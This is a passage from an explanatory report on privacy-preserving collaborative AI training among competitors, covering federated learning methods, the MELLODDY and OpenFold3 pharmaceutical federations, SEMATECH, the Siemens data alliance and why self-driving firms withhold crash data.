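The loss of accuracy depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the task. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016), a network trained to read handwritten digits got 98.3% right without protection, 97% at $\varepsilon = 8$, 95% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 90% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. On a harder task with small photographs, accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% at $\varepsilon = 8$. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De et al., 2022) raised the 73% to 81.4%, but by then models trained without protection scored above 95% on the same photographs.

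Both collections contain tens of thousands of images, with thousands in each category, whereas a pump maker may have twenty logs that end in a failure. If the firm adds enough noise that no single log can noticeably change the model, the model can't learn much from twenty of them. The noise therefore interferes most with learning from the failure logs, which are also the records that most need protection.

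Protecting single records does not protect a rule that all of them follow, such as the final cut after cooling in the earlier example of 10,000 milling programs. The definition's limit rises to $e^{k\varepsilon}$ for $k$ records. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it is about 22,000 for ten programs, and for all 10,000 it is too large to give any meaningful protection. A firm can keep such a rule secret by leaving those programs out of the training.

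### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a trusted execution environment built into a processor, like the one proposed earlier for inspecting inventions. It is designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside. Before sending any data, each firm requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running in the enclave. If it is the program the firms agreed on, each firm sends encrypted data that only the enclave can decrypt.

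The simplest use is to average updates. The program inside can read each update, so it can also check for sabotage. Secure aggregation prevents that check because it hides individual updates. *DIST-FL* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to make aggregation by such a program more secure.

Two partners could go further and put their records into the enclave, creating a data pool with a machine in place of the trusted administrator. The enclave would train the model and release only the finished version, so neither firm could subtract its own part from the merged parameters after each round to work out the other's. However, the records would leave each firm's premises, which some managers will refuse whatever the technical safeguards.

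The firms also have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken enclaves repeatedly. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so two pump makers should not keep it on either company's premises.

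### Synthetic data

A firm can also train a generative model on its records and share synthetic records that resemble them. Its partners can inspect the synthetic records, combine them with their own data and train any model they like, without a coordinator or repeated rounds of joint training.

Synthetic records are useful only to the extent that they preserve the information in the originals. If a pump maker has four logs of bearings that failed in slurry, its generator can produce 400 more, but these will be variations on the same four and may be similar enough to reveal the original logs. If the generator smooths out the differences, the synthetic logs are safer to share but less useful for predicting real failures. The firm can train the generator with differential privacy, but this reduces accuracy, as described above.

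Synthetic data are probably most useful for preparation. Kuo and colleagues found that a lack of data for building prototypes holds projects back, and suggested using public or synthetic data instead. Two pump makers, for example, could exchange a few hundred artificial logs to check whether their formats match before either risks real data.

### Teaching through labels on public examples

In another approach, each firm keeps its records and model private and shares only the model's outputs for a common set of inputs. Lhasa Limited, a British organisation that makes software to predict whether chemicals are toxic, built its Effiris platform this way. Lhasa reported the results in *Using privacy-preserving federated learning to enable pre-competitive cross-industry knowledge sharing*, written with staff from the drug makers UCB, Takeda and GlaxoSmithKline.

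Each member trains a "teacher" model on its own test results, which show whether a molecule acts on a particular protein that it should not affect. All the teachers then label the same 350,000 molecules, whose structures are public. Lhasa collects and checks the labels, merges them into one dataset and sends it to the members. They add it to their own data and train new models. No secret molecule leaves its owner, and the members share no gradients that an attacker could invert.

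To find out whether the labels carried any knowledge, Lhasa trained a "student" model on them alone. It required a score of at least 0.2, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction. The student passed for six of eight proteins and failed for the other two because the members' original data were too one-sided. Lhasa then compared models trained only on local data with models also trained on the merged labels. For the six successful proteins, adding the labels raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.54 and the average share of molecules the models could cover from 50% to 71%. The labels mainly helped the models handle more kinds of molecule. A pump maker would want a similar benefit from a competitor that works with different liquids.

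Pump makers have no equivalent of a public catalogue of molecules, so they would first need to create public examples. They could invent 10,000 combinations of impeller shape, liquid and speed, and have each firm's model predict the wear. The combinations have to resemble real ones, or the predictions will be guesses. Each firm could use a different type of model, which federated averaging does not allow.

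The labels still reveal some information, because a broker that sees one firm's predictions for 10,000 cases could train a fairly good copy of that firm's model, as in the model extraction described earlier. The members therefore depend on Lhasa, which calls itself an "honest broker", to show them only the merged result.

### What each method protects

Firms can combine several of these methods, for example by masking updates that already contain noise. The table covers each one separately.

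| Method | Leak it closes | What it costs | Whom a firm must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Copying of raw files | Accuracy, if the firms' data differ in kind | The coordinator, which sees each update, and the partners, which get the model |
| Secure aggregation | The coordinator's view of single updates | Checks for sabotage and individual contributions | The partners, not to pool their figures; with two firms, the partner completely |
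| Differential privacy | Inferences about single records | Accuracy, especially on rare failures | Whoever adds the noise |
| Enclave | The operator's view of data and updates | Special hardware and inspection of the program | The chip maker and anyone with access to the server |
| Synthetic data | Direct access to the original records | Detail, especially on rare failures | Whoever checked that the generator copied nothing |
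| Labels on public examples | Access to records, updates and private models | A set of realistic public examples | The broker, which sees each firm's labels |

None of these methods alone prevents competitive loss, because the rival still gets a better model. In Khan and colleagues' test with sensor readings, federated training reduced site A's error by 1.3 µm and site B's by 15.4 µm, almost twelve times as much. Suppose A and B were rival firms with very similar products, and quality rose in proportion to the fall in error. Meng and colleagues' condition for two firms competing on price implies that A would refuse to take part if B's improvement were more than 1.7 times its own. A would therefore reject the sensor model even if nothing could leak. In the test with photographs, B's improvement was only 1.5 times A's, so A would agree.

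## What happened when rival drug makers trained models together

Ten pharmaceutical companies trained AI models together between 2019 and 2022 in a project called MELLODDY. Five companies trained another model together in a project that reported its results in September 2026. Drug makers guard their data at least as closely as manufacturers do. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, they often refuse to share their collections of molecules, even molecules that failed.

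### A shared trunk and private heads

Drug makers test molecules in assays, laboratory experiments that measure, for example, whether a molecule blocks a certain protein or damages liver cells. The ten companies in MELLODDY, which included Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, had more than 2.6 billion results from over 40,000 assays on over 21 million molecules, according to *MELLODDY* (2022). These results would fill about 0.3% of a table with a row for every molecule and a column for every assay. Chemists can use a model that predicts some of the missing results to help choose which molecules to make and test.

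Each company wanted to hide its molecules and its results. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even a list of similar molecules across companies was too sensitive to compile. Assay names could also reveal a company's plans. If a company has tested 5,000 molecules on an obscure protein, its competitors can guess what its next drug is meant to do.

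The companies therefore divided the neural network into two parts. The trunk, which they all shared, turns a description of a molecule into a short list of numbers. A head turns those numbers into a prediction for one assay, and each company kept its own heads. In simplified form,

$$h = f(Wx), \qquad p_t = \sigma(v_t\cdot h)$$

where $x$ lists the chemical fragments in the molecule, $W$ contains the trunk's parameters, $f$ is a simple fixed function, $h$ is the trunk's output, $v_t$ contains the parameters of the head for assay $t$, and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability.

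Suppose the trunk's output for a molecule is (0.8, 0.2). Company A's head for liver damage has the parameters 3 and −1, so its score is 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.2, which means a 90% probability of damage. Company B's head for another assay has the parameters −1 and 4, so its score is 0, which means a probability of 50%. During training, each company adjusts the trunk and its own heads but shares only the changes to the trunk. B's results then improve the trunk that A uses, although A never learns what B measured.

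Keeping the heads private also makes the test results harder to reconstruct. A trunk update depends on the prediction error multiplied by the head's parameter. A product of 0.3 could come from an error of 0.1 and a parameter of 3, or an error of 0.3 and a parameter of 1. The update can still reveal fragments of the molecule, so the companies also needed secure updates. Auditors examined the platform's privacy and security. Such an audit can confirm that the software sends only what it should, but it cannot rule out that a partner infers something from the finished trunk.

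Private heads also limit competitive loss. B gets better predictions for the assays it already runs, but it cannot use the joint model to predict results for an assay that only A has run, because A's head never leaves A. Two pump makers could divide a model in the same way without having to tell each other what they were predicting. They would share a trunk that processes vibration readings, while one maker's head might predict bearing wear in micrometres and the other's might predict days until a seal leaks.

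The secrecy made it harder to test the model fairly. If one company trains on a molecule and another has a nearly identical one in its test set, the joint model looks better than it is. Nobody could compare molecules across companies to prevent this, but each company could apply the same sorting rule to its own data. One such rule assigns molecules to the training or test set by their central ring structure, so all molecules with the same core end up in the same set at every company.

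### How much the ten companies gained

Each of the ten companies improved its own models on average. The gains were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, gives them as a share of the distance to a perfect score:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{s_{\text{joint}}-s_{\text{alone}}}{1-s_{\text{alone}}}$$

For models that sort molecules into active and inactive, training together closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The companies' own models had scored 0.6 to 0.8, so a typical score rose from 0.70 to about 0.712. This score is an average of precision, the share of molecules flagged as active that really are. If a company tested 1,000 flagged molecules, about 712 would be active instead of 700. For models that predict a quantity, such as how strongly a molecule acts, training together closed 2% of the gap to perfect predictions. These models had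 explained 30% to 40% of the variation in the measurements, so a typical one went from 35% to about 36.3%.

Training together widened the range of molecules the companies' models could handle more than it improved their accuracy. With conformal prediction, a model gives a definite answer only when it can keep its error rate below a chosen limit. The measure of how often models could answer rose by a median of 12%. If that is a relative increase, a company whose model had given definite answers for 500 of 1,000 new molecules would now get them for about 560. Lhasa's shared labels also extended the models' coverage more than their accuracy.

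More data kept improving the predictions, but with diminishing returns, as one would expect of companies whose models already gained little from additional data. The gains were markedly larger for pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug) and for standard safety tests. Every drug maker has to assess these properties for every molecule, whatever disease it is working on, so the partners' data are relevant to the same task. These results also reveal less about a company's plans than tests on a newly chosen protein.

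Drug makers had already shared safety data more openly. In eTRANSAFE, another European project, they shared information from over 10,000 drug safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. In this case, the most useful data to share were also among the least sensitive, unlike the pump makers' failure logs.

People in the field generally considered MELLODDY's improvements small, according to *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase (网易). The cancer review also calls them modest and adds that federated learning does not remove differences in how companies design assays and describe their results. The reported improvements are averages across thousands of assays, so a company could gain overall while some of its models got worse. MELLODDY showed that ten competitors could train a model together without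 exposing their records, but it gave them little commercial reason to do so again for the same purpose.

### The AISB Network and OpenFold3

The later project tackled a task with much scarcer data. To improve a drug candidate, chemists want to see exactly how it sits in the protein it acts on. They can find out by growing crystals of the two together and examining them with X-rays, but this is slow. A co-folding model predicts the protein's shape and the molecule's position together.

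Developers train such models on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 structures. Only about 10,600 of these contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris, a Berlin company, sells federated learning software and runs the AISB Network, an alliance of nine pharmaceutical companies, so it has a commercial interest in the project's success. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* also describes a shortage of public structures with molecules bound to proteins.

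In March 2025, the news site STAT reported that AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson planned to train OpenFold3, an open co-folding model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, on their own structures (Apheris, *AbbVie, J&J to add proprietary data to AI protein model*). Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined them that October. In Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025), a Bristol Myers Squibb vice president said the project would advance predictive models "in ways no single organization could achieve alone". The five companies added 20,167 structures to the 10,600 public ones, roughly tripling the number relevant to drugs.

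AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson took on some first-mover disadvantage by committing staff and their reputations before the others had joined, but they did not have to hand over data first. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes a training run in which each round ended only when all five companies had sent their updates, and no company could enter a cycle until its computers and security approvals were ready. If one company had stopped sending updates, the run would have paused, and the others would have lost time but kept their data.

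In each training round, the faster companies have to wait for the slowest. In an example from Apheris, four companies finish a round in two minutes and the fifth takes 24 seconds longer, so after 100 rounds the other four have each waited 40 minutes. Even short delays became expensive because 80 specialised processors were reserved for almost a month, and the engineers had to track down a slow network connection during the early runs.

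According to 网易, the hardest part was getting the data into the same form. The five companies stored their structures in different file formats, with different names and annotations. They agreed on a common description, minimum quality standards and rules for which structures to include, and each company then checked its own files in-house. When one company solved a problem with an unusual file, the others could use the solution.

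Apheris says the project took less than ten weeks, but one of its web pages counts from the first federated training run and another from the signing of the contract. Neither count includes the preparation beforehand. About 18 months passed between STAT's report and the published results, and a manufacturer planning a similar project should probably expect a timeline closer to that.

### What the joint model achieved

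The results appeared in September 2026, and Ewen Callaway reported on them in Nature on 14 September ("Drug firms' secret data supercharge AI protein models"). The companies had set aside 1,056 of their private structures to test the model. They chose projects unlikely to appear in another partner's training data, so that the model could not score well just by having seen a similar case.

The test used two measures. The first is the share of structures in which the model scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for reproducing the contact area between protein and molecule. The second is the share in which it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position, a little more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. The table combines figures from 网易 and from Apheris' *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*.

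| Model | Accurate contact area | Molecule in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the joint training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| Joint model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

Out of 1,000 such structures, the joint model would place the molecule correctly in about 468 and Boltz-2 in about 365. That is a large difference for chemists deciding which molecule to make next, although the joint model still gets more than half of the positions wrong. Apheris advertises an 11-point lead on both measures, but the lead on position is 10 points.

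The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 1,056 structures were independent, random variation would seldom move either percentage by more than three points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because several structures may come from the same project and succeed or fail together.

The team tested whether newer public data could explain the improvement by training a control model from the same starting point on all public structures up to November 2025, but no private ones. It did clearly worse than the joint model, so the private structures made the difference. The joint model also got better at predicting how proteins fit together, although nobody had trained it for that. On 443 structures made of several protein chains, it reproduced the contact area well in 62.6% of cases, compared with about 40% for a public model.

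For a company deciding whether to take part, the more important comparison is with a model trained only on its own data. Apheris says the joint model beat all the models trained on one company's data, but the lead it advertises is over public models. A company working alone must be able to get part of the 18-point improvement in position. Gabriele Corso, the chief executive of Boltz, told reporters that his company had also seen clear improvements when it trained models on individual drug makers' private data. The test structures also came from the same five companies as the training data, so they probably resemble that data more than another company's structures would.

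Measured the same way as MELLODDY, the joint model closed about a quarter of the gap between the original OpenFold3 and a perfect score, compared with MELLODDY's 4% and 2%. The results aren't directly comparable, because MELLODDY's baseline was a model that each company had already trained on its own data. NetEase attributes the larger gain to a better underlying model, more mature software and improved federated learning methods. Scarce data probably also contributed. The five companies had about 4,000 structures each on average, so joint training let a typical partner's model learn from five times as many, on a task that public data covered poorly.

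The team attacked the finished model, trying to reconstruct training data and to determine whether particular structures had been in the training set. It found no exploitable leak. It also argued that the second attack requires the complete experimental structure of a molecule and its protein, so an attacker who could run it would learn almost nothing new. The earlier attacks on models of molecular properties needed only a list of candidate molecules, so structural data has an advantage here. But the people who built the model also reported the tests, and new attacks may succeed where these failed.

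It is also unclear how the joint model ranks among the newest systems, because the team had not tested it on public benchmarks or compared it with the latest generation of models. On one of those benchmarks, several public models place more than 75% of molecules correctly, about twice the share that Boltz-2 placed correctly on the companies' private structures. A University of Basel study, published in Nature Communications in October 2025, suggests why. The researchers changed key parts of the structures in ways that should have altered how the molecules bind, but the models' predictions barely changed, which indicates that the models had largely memorised their training data. Access to realistic test cases may therefore be a separate benefit of collaboration.

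### Who may use the model, and who came back

The participating companies own the joint model's parameters, and each receives the whole model regardless of how many structures it contributed. This is simpler than the payment schemes described earlier, and easier to accept when each company contributes several thousand structures. The four network members that did not take part in this project get neither ownership nor the model, so the participants form a closed group of the kind that did best in the economic models.

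By late September 2026, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson had announced a follow-up called AISB Bind. They are training a model to predict how tightly a molecule binds to its target protein. They want to use it to search large collections of molecules for promising ones and to improve those they find. Besides structures, they contribute measurements of binding strength and results from automated tests of many molecules.

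Three of AISB Bind's four founders had taken part in the OpenFold3 project and had seen how the joint model performed on their own structures. Their decision to continue is better evidence that the project was worth the effort than any press release. The fourth founder, AstraZeneca, had taken part in MELLODDY. Binding strengths are also more central to a company's research than structures are, so the partners seem to have become more willing to share. AISB Bind has not reported results yet, and Astex and Takeda were not among its founders.

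### The company that kept its model to itself

By contrast, Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has no plans to reveal how its system IsoDDE works, according to Scientific American. In 2026 the company reported that IsoDDE predicted binding strength better than both Boltz-2 and slow physics-based calculations. AlQuraishi was especially impressed by its predictions for molecules very different from those in its training data, and thought Isomorphic must have done "something pretty novel".

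Isomorphic loses no competitive advantage, because no rival gets its model. Its success also shows that sharing data is not the only way to improve a model. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from a new method and how much from data. Scientific American raises the possibility that Isomorphic used private data from its pharmaceutical partners. If it did, IsoDDE would be more like a vendor's arrangement than the work of a company working alone.

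Isomorphic's lead in predicting structures did not last long. In July 2026, Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE, whose code and parameters anyone can download. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that it matches IsoDDE's accuracy in co-folding. That makes secrecy less valuable, as secrecy was for the steel mills whose know-how a competent engineer could reproduce in a few weeks. It also puts pressure on the AISB companies, since a joint model is worth the effort only while it outperforms what they can download for free.

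Eli Lilly's TuneLab platform, launched in September 2025, gives small biotechnology companies free use of 18 models that Lilly trained on data it had spent $1 billion to produce. In return, the companies let Lilly train the models on their data, as *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* explains. Lilly is sharing with companies much smaller than itself, few of which could take a large part of its sales.

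### Which conditions engineering lacks

Patents probably made it easier for the drug makers to share, although none of the companies quoted in Apheris' 2025 announcement mentioned them. A company can patent a molecule itself, and then even a rival with an excellent model can't sell it until the patent expires, usually 20 years after the application. Before applying, the company depends on secrecy as much as any manufacturer does, which explains why MELLODDY's partners would not even compare their molecules.

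A pump maker can patent a new impeller, but a rival with a better model may reach the same efficiency with a different shape. Much of the pump maker's other know-how, such as cutting speeds and heat treatments, is poorly suited to patents. A patent application would publish the method, and the pump maker could hardly check whether a rival was using it inside its own factory. Patents in engineering therefore protect less of what a shared model would pass on.

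Drug makers also compete directly on only some of their products. A cancer drug takes no patients from a migraine drug, even if the same model helped to discover both. In the earlier example, the larger pump maker gained 6.4% from its own better model and lost 10.7% because its rival improved. If a drug maker gained 6.4% on each of 50 equally valuable projects, but faced a partner's competing drug on only five, its average loss would be 10.7% × 5/50, or about 1.1%, leaving a net gain of more than 5%.

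The companies' products do overlap, though. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and Bristol Myers Squibb all sell drugs for psoriasis, yet they trained the model together. The limited extent of the overlap explains why sharing benefits a company better than the slow pace of drug development does. New drugs take about ten years to reach patients, and most candidates fail, which makes a rival's gain seem remote but delays the company's own gain just as much. A pump maker and a compressor maker that use similar bearings might also have the advantage of limited overlap, but two makers of nearly identical pumps do not.

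A common way of describing the data matters almost as much. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text that means the same in every laboratory, and the Protein Data Bank has given structural biologists a shared format for decades. Even so, the AISB companies found aligning their data the hardest part. Data on biological drugs such as antibodies is harder to align, because companies test them under different conditions and record the results in different formats. Five companies are running a pilot called FAITE to find out whether federated learning can help with these drugs too.

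Engineering data are more like the data for biological drugs. Private heads would let pump makers predict different things, but a shared trunk still needs inputs that mean the same thing at every firm. Engineers can partly achieve this for vibration logs by expressing frequencies as multiples of the shaft speed. A bearing fault at 90 Hz in a pump turning 25 times a second and one at 180 Hz in a pump turning 50 times a second both appear at 3.6 times the shaft speed. Milling programs have no comparable conversion, because the best speed depends on the machine, the cutter and how firmly the part is clamped.

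The drug makers also had a neutral operator, Apheris, which sells no drugs and gains nothing from learning which protein AbbVie is studying. Manufacturers could hire a neutral operator too. They would have to be more careful with a supplier of machines or design software that offers to do the job, because it could use what it learned to improve the products it sells to all of them.

Computing costs need not be an obstacle for large manufacturers. Each AISB company used 16 processors for about a month, or some 11,500 processor-hours, which would cost less than €60,000 at an assumed €5 an hour. The specialists who prepared the data and obtained security approval probably cost much more. Pharmaceutical companies have such people on staff, unlike a machine shop with 15 employees.

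The drug makers also had a common reason to work together, since they did not want to depend on Google for protein models. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that this led them to help pay for OpenFold, in return for early access and a say in its research.

Their support gave the five companies a good public model to start from, which engineering almost entirely lacks. OpenFold3 had already learned the general rules of protein structure from the public archive, so a few thousand private structures per company were enough to improve it considerably. Pump makers have no public archive of failures and no open model trained on one. They would have to train their model entirely on their own records, including for basics that none of them considers secret.

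Governments can help create such an archive. Researchers in the British government's OpenBind project aim to produce more than 500,000 structures of proteins with bound molecules within five years and to publish them all. That would be about 25 times as many as the five drug makers contributed. OpenBind released its first data and a first model in August 2026. A public laboratory could do something similar for pumps by running a few hundred of them to failure in water and slurry, then publishing the logs. No manufacturer would have to contribute data first.

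## What manufacturers have agreed to share, and on what terms

Competing manufacturers tried to pool engineering knowledge long before they could train AI models on it. In 1987, fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH because they were losing sales to Japanese competitors. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million a year, and the US government added about $100 million a year in the early years.

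### What the chip makers would not bring

SEMATECH's founders planned to develop complete production processes at its factory in Austin, Texas, and then use them in their own plants. A process is the sequence of several hundred steps, with exact temperatures, gases and times, that turns a silicon wafer into chips. The members competed on these settings. If one firm gets 80 working chips from a wafer and another gets 60 with the same equipment, the second firm's cost per chip is a third higher. Few members wanted to bring their newest process to a factory where their competitors' engineers worked.

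IBM and AT&T supplied processes for making memory chips for the factory to practise on. IBM risked little by sharing its process, because it used its memory chips mainly in its own computers and did not sell them in competition with the other members.

Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) describe in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* how SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers, shifted from cooperation among its members to cooperation with their suppliers. It paid for improvements to the machines that print, etch and clean wafers, and tested the results. To help a supplier fix an etching machine, a chip maker had to disclose how often the machine broke down, but it could keep its recipe secret. All the members got better machines, and each used them in a manufacturing process it did not have to share.

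The change made free-riding easier, since chip makers outside SEMATECH could buy the better machines too. At first, members could order them before anyone else, which angered smaller firms that had not joined. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. They took this as evidence that the members had stopped paying separately for the same work. The estimate does not show how much of the saving came from sharing know-how and how much from splitting costs.

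### The Siemens Data Alliance

Machine builders have since made a similar choice by giving data to a common supplier. On 23 September 2025, Siemens and several machine builders formed a data alliance and agreed to exchange engineering, manufacturing and machine data. *Siemens and Machine Builders Agree on Data Alliance* (2025) lists the members as Grob, Trumpf, Chiron, Renishaw, Heller, the Voith Group and the Machine Tool Laboratory of RWTH Aachen University. Hannover Messe's *'Deutschland-Tempo' for industrial AI* (2025) calls the alliance a significant development for a "traditionally closed sector".

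Grob, Heller and Chiron compete directly because all three build machining centres, computer-controlled milling machines that change their own tools. The other members overlap less. Trumpf mainly makes laser cutting machines, and Voith makes paper machines and hydroelectric turbines. Renishaw makes measuring probes that machine shops fit to machining centres, so its products complement those of Grob, Heller and Chiron. In the economic models described earlier, most pairs of members would have little to fear from each other.

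Siemens wants the data for its Industrial Foundation Model, a large model that developers could adapt to many industrial tasks. It had presented the concept in April 2025. Siemens' *Machine manufacturers join forces* (2025) names four uses, which differ in the know-how they could pass on:

| Use named by Siemens | Records it would probably need | What a competing builder could gain |
|---|---|---|
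| Writing machine-tool programs | Programs, part drawings and cutting data | Speeds and sequences that another firm spent years working out |
| Predicting breakdowns | Sensor logs with failure dates | Knowledge of which components fail, and when |
| Adjusting a process as it runs | Sensor readings and measurements of the finished part | Ways of keeping within tight tolerances |
| Saving energy | Power readings and machine settings | Lower electricity use |

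Siemens gives most prominence to the first use, which would pass on the most know-how.

The members anonymise their data, but anonymised data can still reveal a manufacturer's know-how. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, describes a hypothetical manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of failure records, quality reports and troubleshooting guides. The vendor removes names and serial numbers, but its system can still learn which failures the manufacturer takes seriously and which repairs worked. Anonymising helps most with incidental information, such as the names of customers or unreleased products.

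### What contributors get in return

Peter Koerte, who heads Siemens' Smart Infrastructure division, described the terms to Forsdick in October 2026. Siemens uses the data only for training, and the company that created the data still owns it. In return, the company gets access to the model and can ask Siemens to develop new uses. Koerte was speaking generally about companies that share data with Siemens and did not mention the alliance, so its members may have agreed to different terms.

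If Siemens keeps to the first term, it cannot sell a builder's records or pass them to another builder. But training itself transfers know-how, so the builder could still lose competitive advantage even if its records are never copied. Because the builder keeps ownership of its records, it can also use them elsewhere, for instance by offering them to Prometheus, a startup founded by Jeff Bezos that develops AI for designing and making products such as cars and jet engines. However, owning the records does not give the builder a share in the model, whereas the drug makers in the AISB Network own the parameters of their joint model.

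Accounts differ on whether the builders can see one another's data. Plant Services' *Siemens and machine tool companies agree to share data for AI development* (2025) describes an agreement to share engineering data "with each other". Koerte says companies give data to Siemens and get a model back. The difference matters to companies such as Heller because a competitor's engineer could read a program in a shared folder but would have to infer its contents from a model.

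A builder's gain from contributing data depends on who else can get the model, and Siemens has not specified this in its announcements. Suppose a machine shop needs 10 hours to program a new part, and a model trained on the other members' data saves 3 of those hours on any builder's machines. Adding one more builder's data would raise the saving to 3.4 hours.

| What that builder does | Hours saved on its own machines | Hours saved on its rivals' machines |
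|---|---|---|
| Contributes | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Stays out and cannot get the model | 0 | 3.0 |
| Stays out and buys the model later | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If only contributors get the model, the builder has good reason to join, because its rivals' machines will become easier to program whether or not it does, and its own records would make them only slightly easier. If Siemens sells the model to everyone, contributing saves the builder's customers only 24 more minutes per part and gives it no lead over its rivals, so it might prefer to benefit from the model without contributing.

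A machine builder's data may help its own machines most. Two machining centres can differ in stiffness and acceleration, so the best program for one may be a poor one for the other. If contributing data saved 4.5 hours on the builder's own machines and 3.1 on its rivals', the builder would gain a lead of 1.4 hours, and so would have a reason to contribute even if anyone could buy the model. The right to request new uses could give it a similar advantage if it asked for functions that suited its own machines.

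The alliance also reduces the first-mover disadvantage. Siemens announced the members together and plans to invest in the model, so no builder had to pay for a joint project while waiting for the others. Each builder still has to prepare its data and may need its customers' permission under the Data Act.

### Trusting the supplier instead of the rivals

Under Koerte's terms, a builder has to worry less about how its rivals use its files and more about how Siemens uses them. Koerte regards trust as one of Siemens' main advantages, and said its long-standing customers "trust us to take utmost care of their data". He said BMW and AstraZeneca will not put their data on the internet, so they need someone they trust to train models for them.

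Siemens does not compete with Grob or Heller in selling machining centres, so it has little reason to favour either. But it is less neutral than Apheris was for the drug makers. Siemens makes the controllers that run many machine tools, and software for programming them. A better model could help Siemens sell both to every builder, including those that contributed nothing. The model could also compete with the programming software that Trumpf, a member, sells for its own machines.

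A builder might also become more dependent on Siemens. If its customers come to rely on programs that the model writes, the builder will find it harder to switch to another maker's controllers, and Siemens could raise its prices. The builder could not easily take its contribution back, either.

Federated learning would let builders keep their records away from Siemens, but the announcements describe an exchange of anonymised data and do not mention federated learning. This may be because a developer building a large model from many file formats has to inspect the files, find errors and try different ways of combining them, all of which is harder when the data stay with their owners.

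### What Siemens has delivered so far

The model was still in development in October 2026, more than a year after the builders joined. Koerte said it could shorten engineering cycles by up to 40%, but Forsdick gives no measurements to support this. The alliance has published no figures comparing a joint model with one trained on a single builder's data.

Siemens has launched another product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, which carries out engineering tasks in factory automation. Siemens says it is available to more than 600,000 users of TIA Portal, the company's software for programming factory controllers. Siemens does not attribute the product to the alliance's data, so its launch does not show that the alliance has produced anything.

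Siemens also plans to bring in more companies, including some from outside the machine-tool industry, which would add data but few direct rivals of the existing members. So far, the alliance shows that three close competitors were willing to sign an agreement with the same supplier. The drug makers' second joint project is stronger evidence that sharing data is worthwhile.

### Why driving companies withhold crash data

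*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) can help explain why so few manufacturers go even this far. The paper draws on interviews in 2023 with twelve people from twelve organisations that develop self-driving vehicles. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half for specialists in autonomous driving, and three also had academic affiliations. The interviews were about records of crashes and near-crashes, which the companies need to make their vehicles safer but rarely share beyond what regulators require.

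All twelve interviewees saw the benefits of sharing data. One complained that test cars from many companies keep driving around the San Francisco Bay Area "and just collect the same data over and over". Most of the interviewees' companies already blurred faces, so privacy was not a decisive obstacle. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that some firms may use privacy as an excuse not to share.

The main obstacle was that the data reveal how a company works. The interviewees described four kinds of knowledge that an outsider could extract:

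- **What the company considers dangerous.** One team used a person lying on the ground as a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. Anyone who saw which scenes the team had collected could learn this trick.
- **How it builds its models.** The format and labels of the data give clues to the sensors and the software, including prototypes that the company has not released.
- **Where its system fails.** One engineer's team looked at every image the model got wrong, worked out why, and added similar images to the training set. The finished set therefore works as a list of the system's past weaknesses.
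- **Who might be liable.** Many rare events involve illegal driving, such as drivers looking at their phones.

The first three are forms of leakage, but they come more from how the records are chosen and arranged than from any single record, so hiding individual records with differential privacy would not prevent them. Federated learning keeps each company's files in-house, but partners still have to agree on what the model should predict. A company that proposes "person on the ground" as a category has already disclosed its trick. The drug makers in MELLODDY avoided this problem with their private heads.

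Liability gives manufacturers another reason to refuse to pool data. A pump maker's failure logs might show that it knew about a weak seal a year before the seal failed and flooded a customer's basement. If those logs are in a data pool, more people can find them, and the customer's lawyers have more places to look. Keeping the logs in-house reduces this risk, although a court may still order the pump maker to produce them.

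The records are also expensive to prepare. One interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label data. Events such as near-crashes are not marked in the raw recordings, so much of the work is finding them. Sandhaus and colleagues report that this makes sharing contentious even between teams in the same company.

Another interviewee said that "everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage". Such beliefs can block deals that would benefit everyone. In the earlier quantity-competition model, two similar pump makers with 500 records each would both gain by pooling. But if each believes it has 700 useful records and its rival has 300, both will refuse, because each expects to give up a lead it doesn't have. Driving companies may not all be mistaken, however, since one may have the best labels and another the best simulations.

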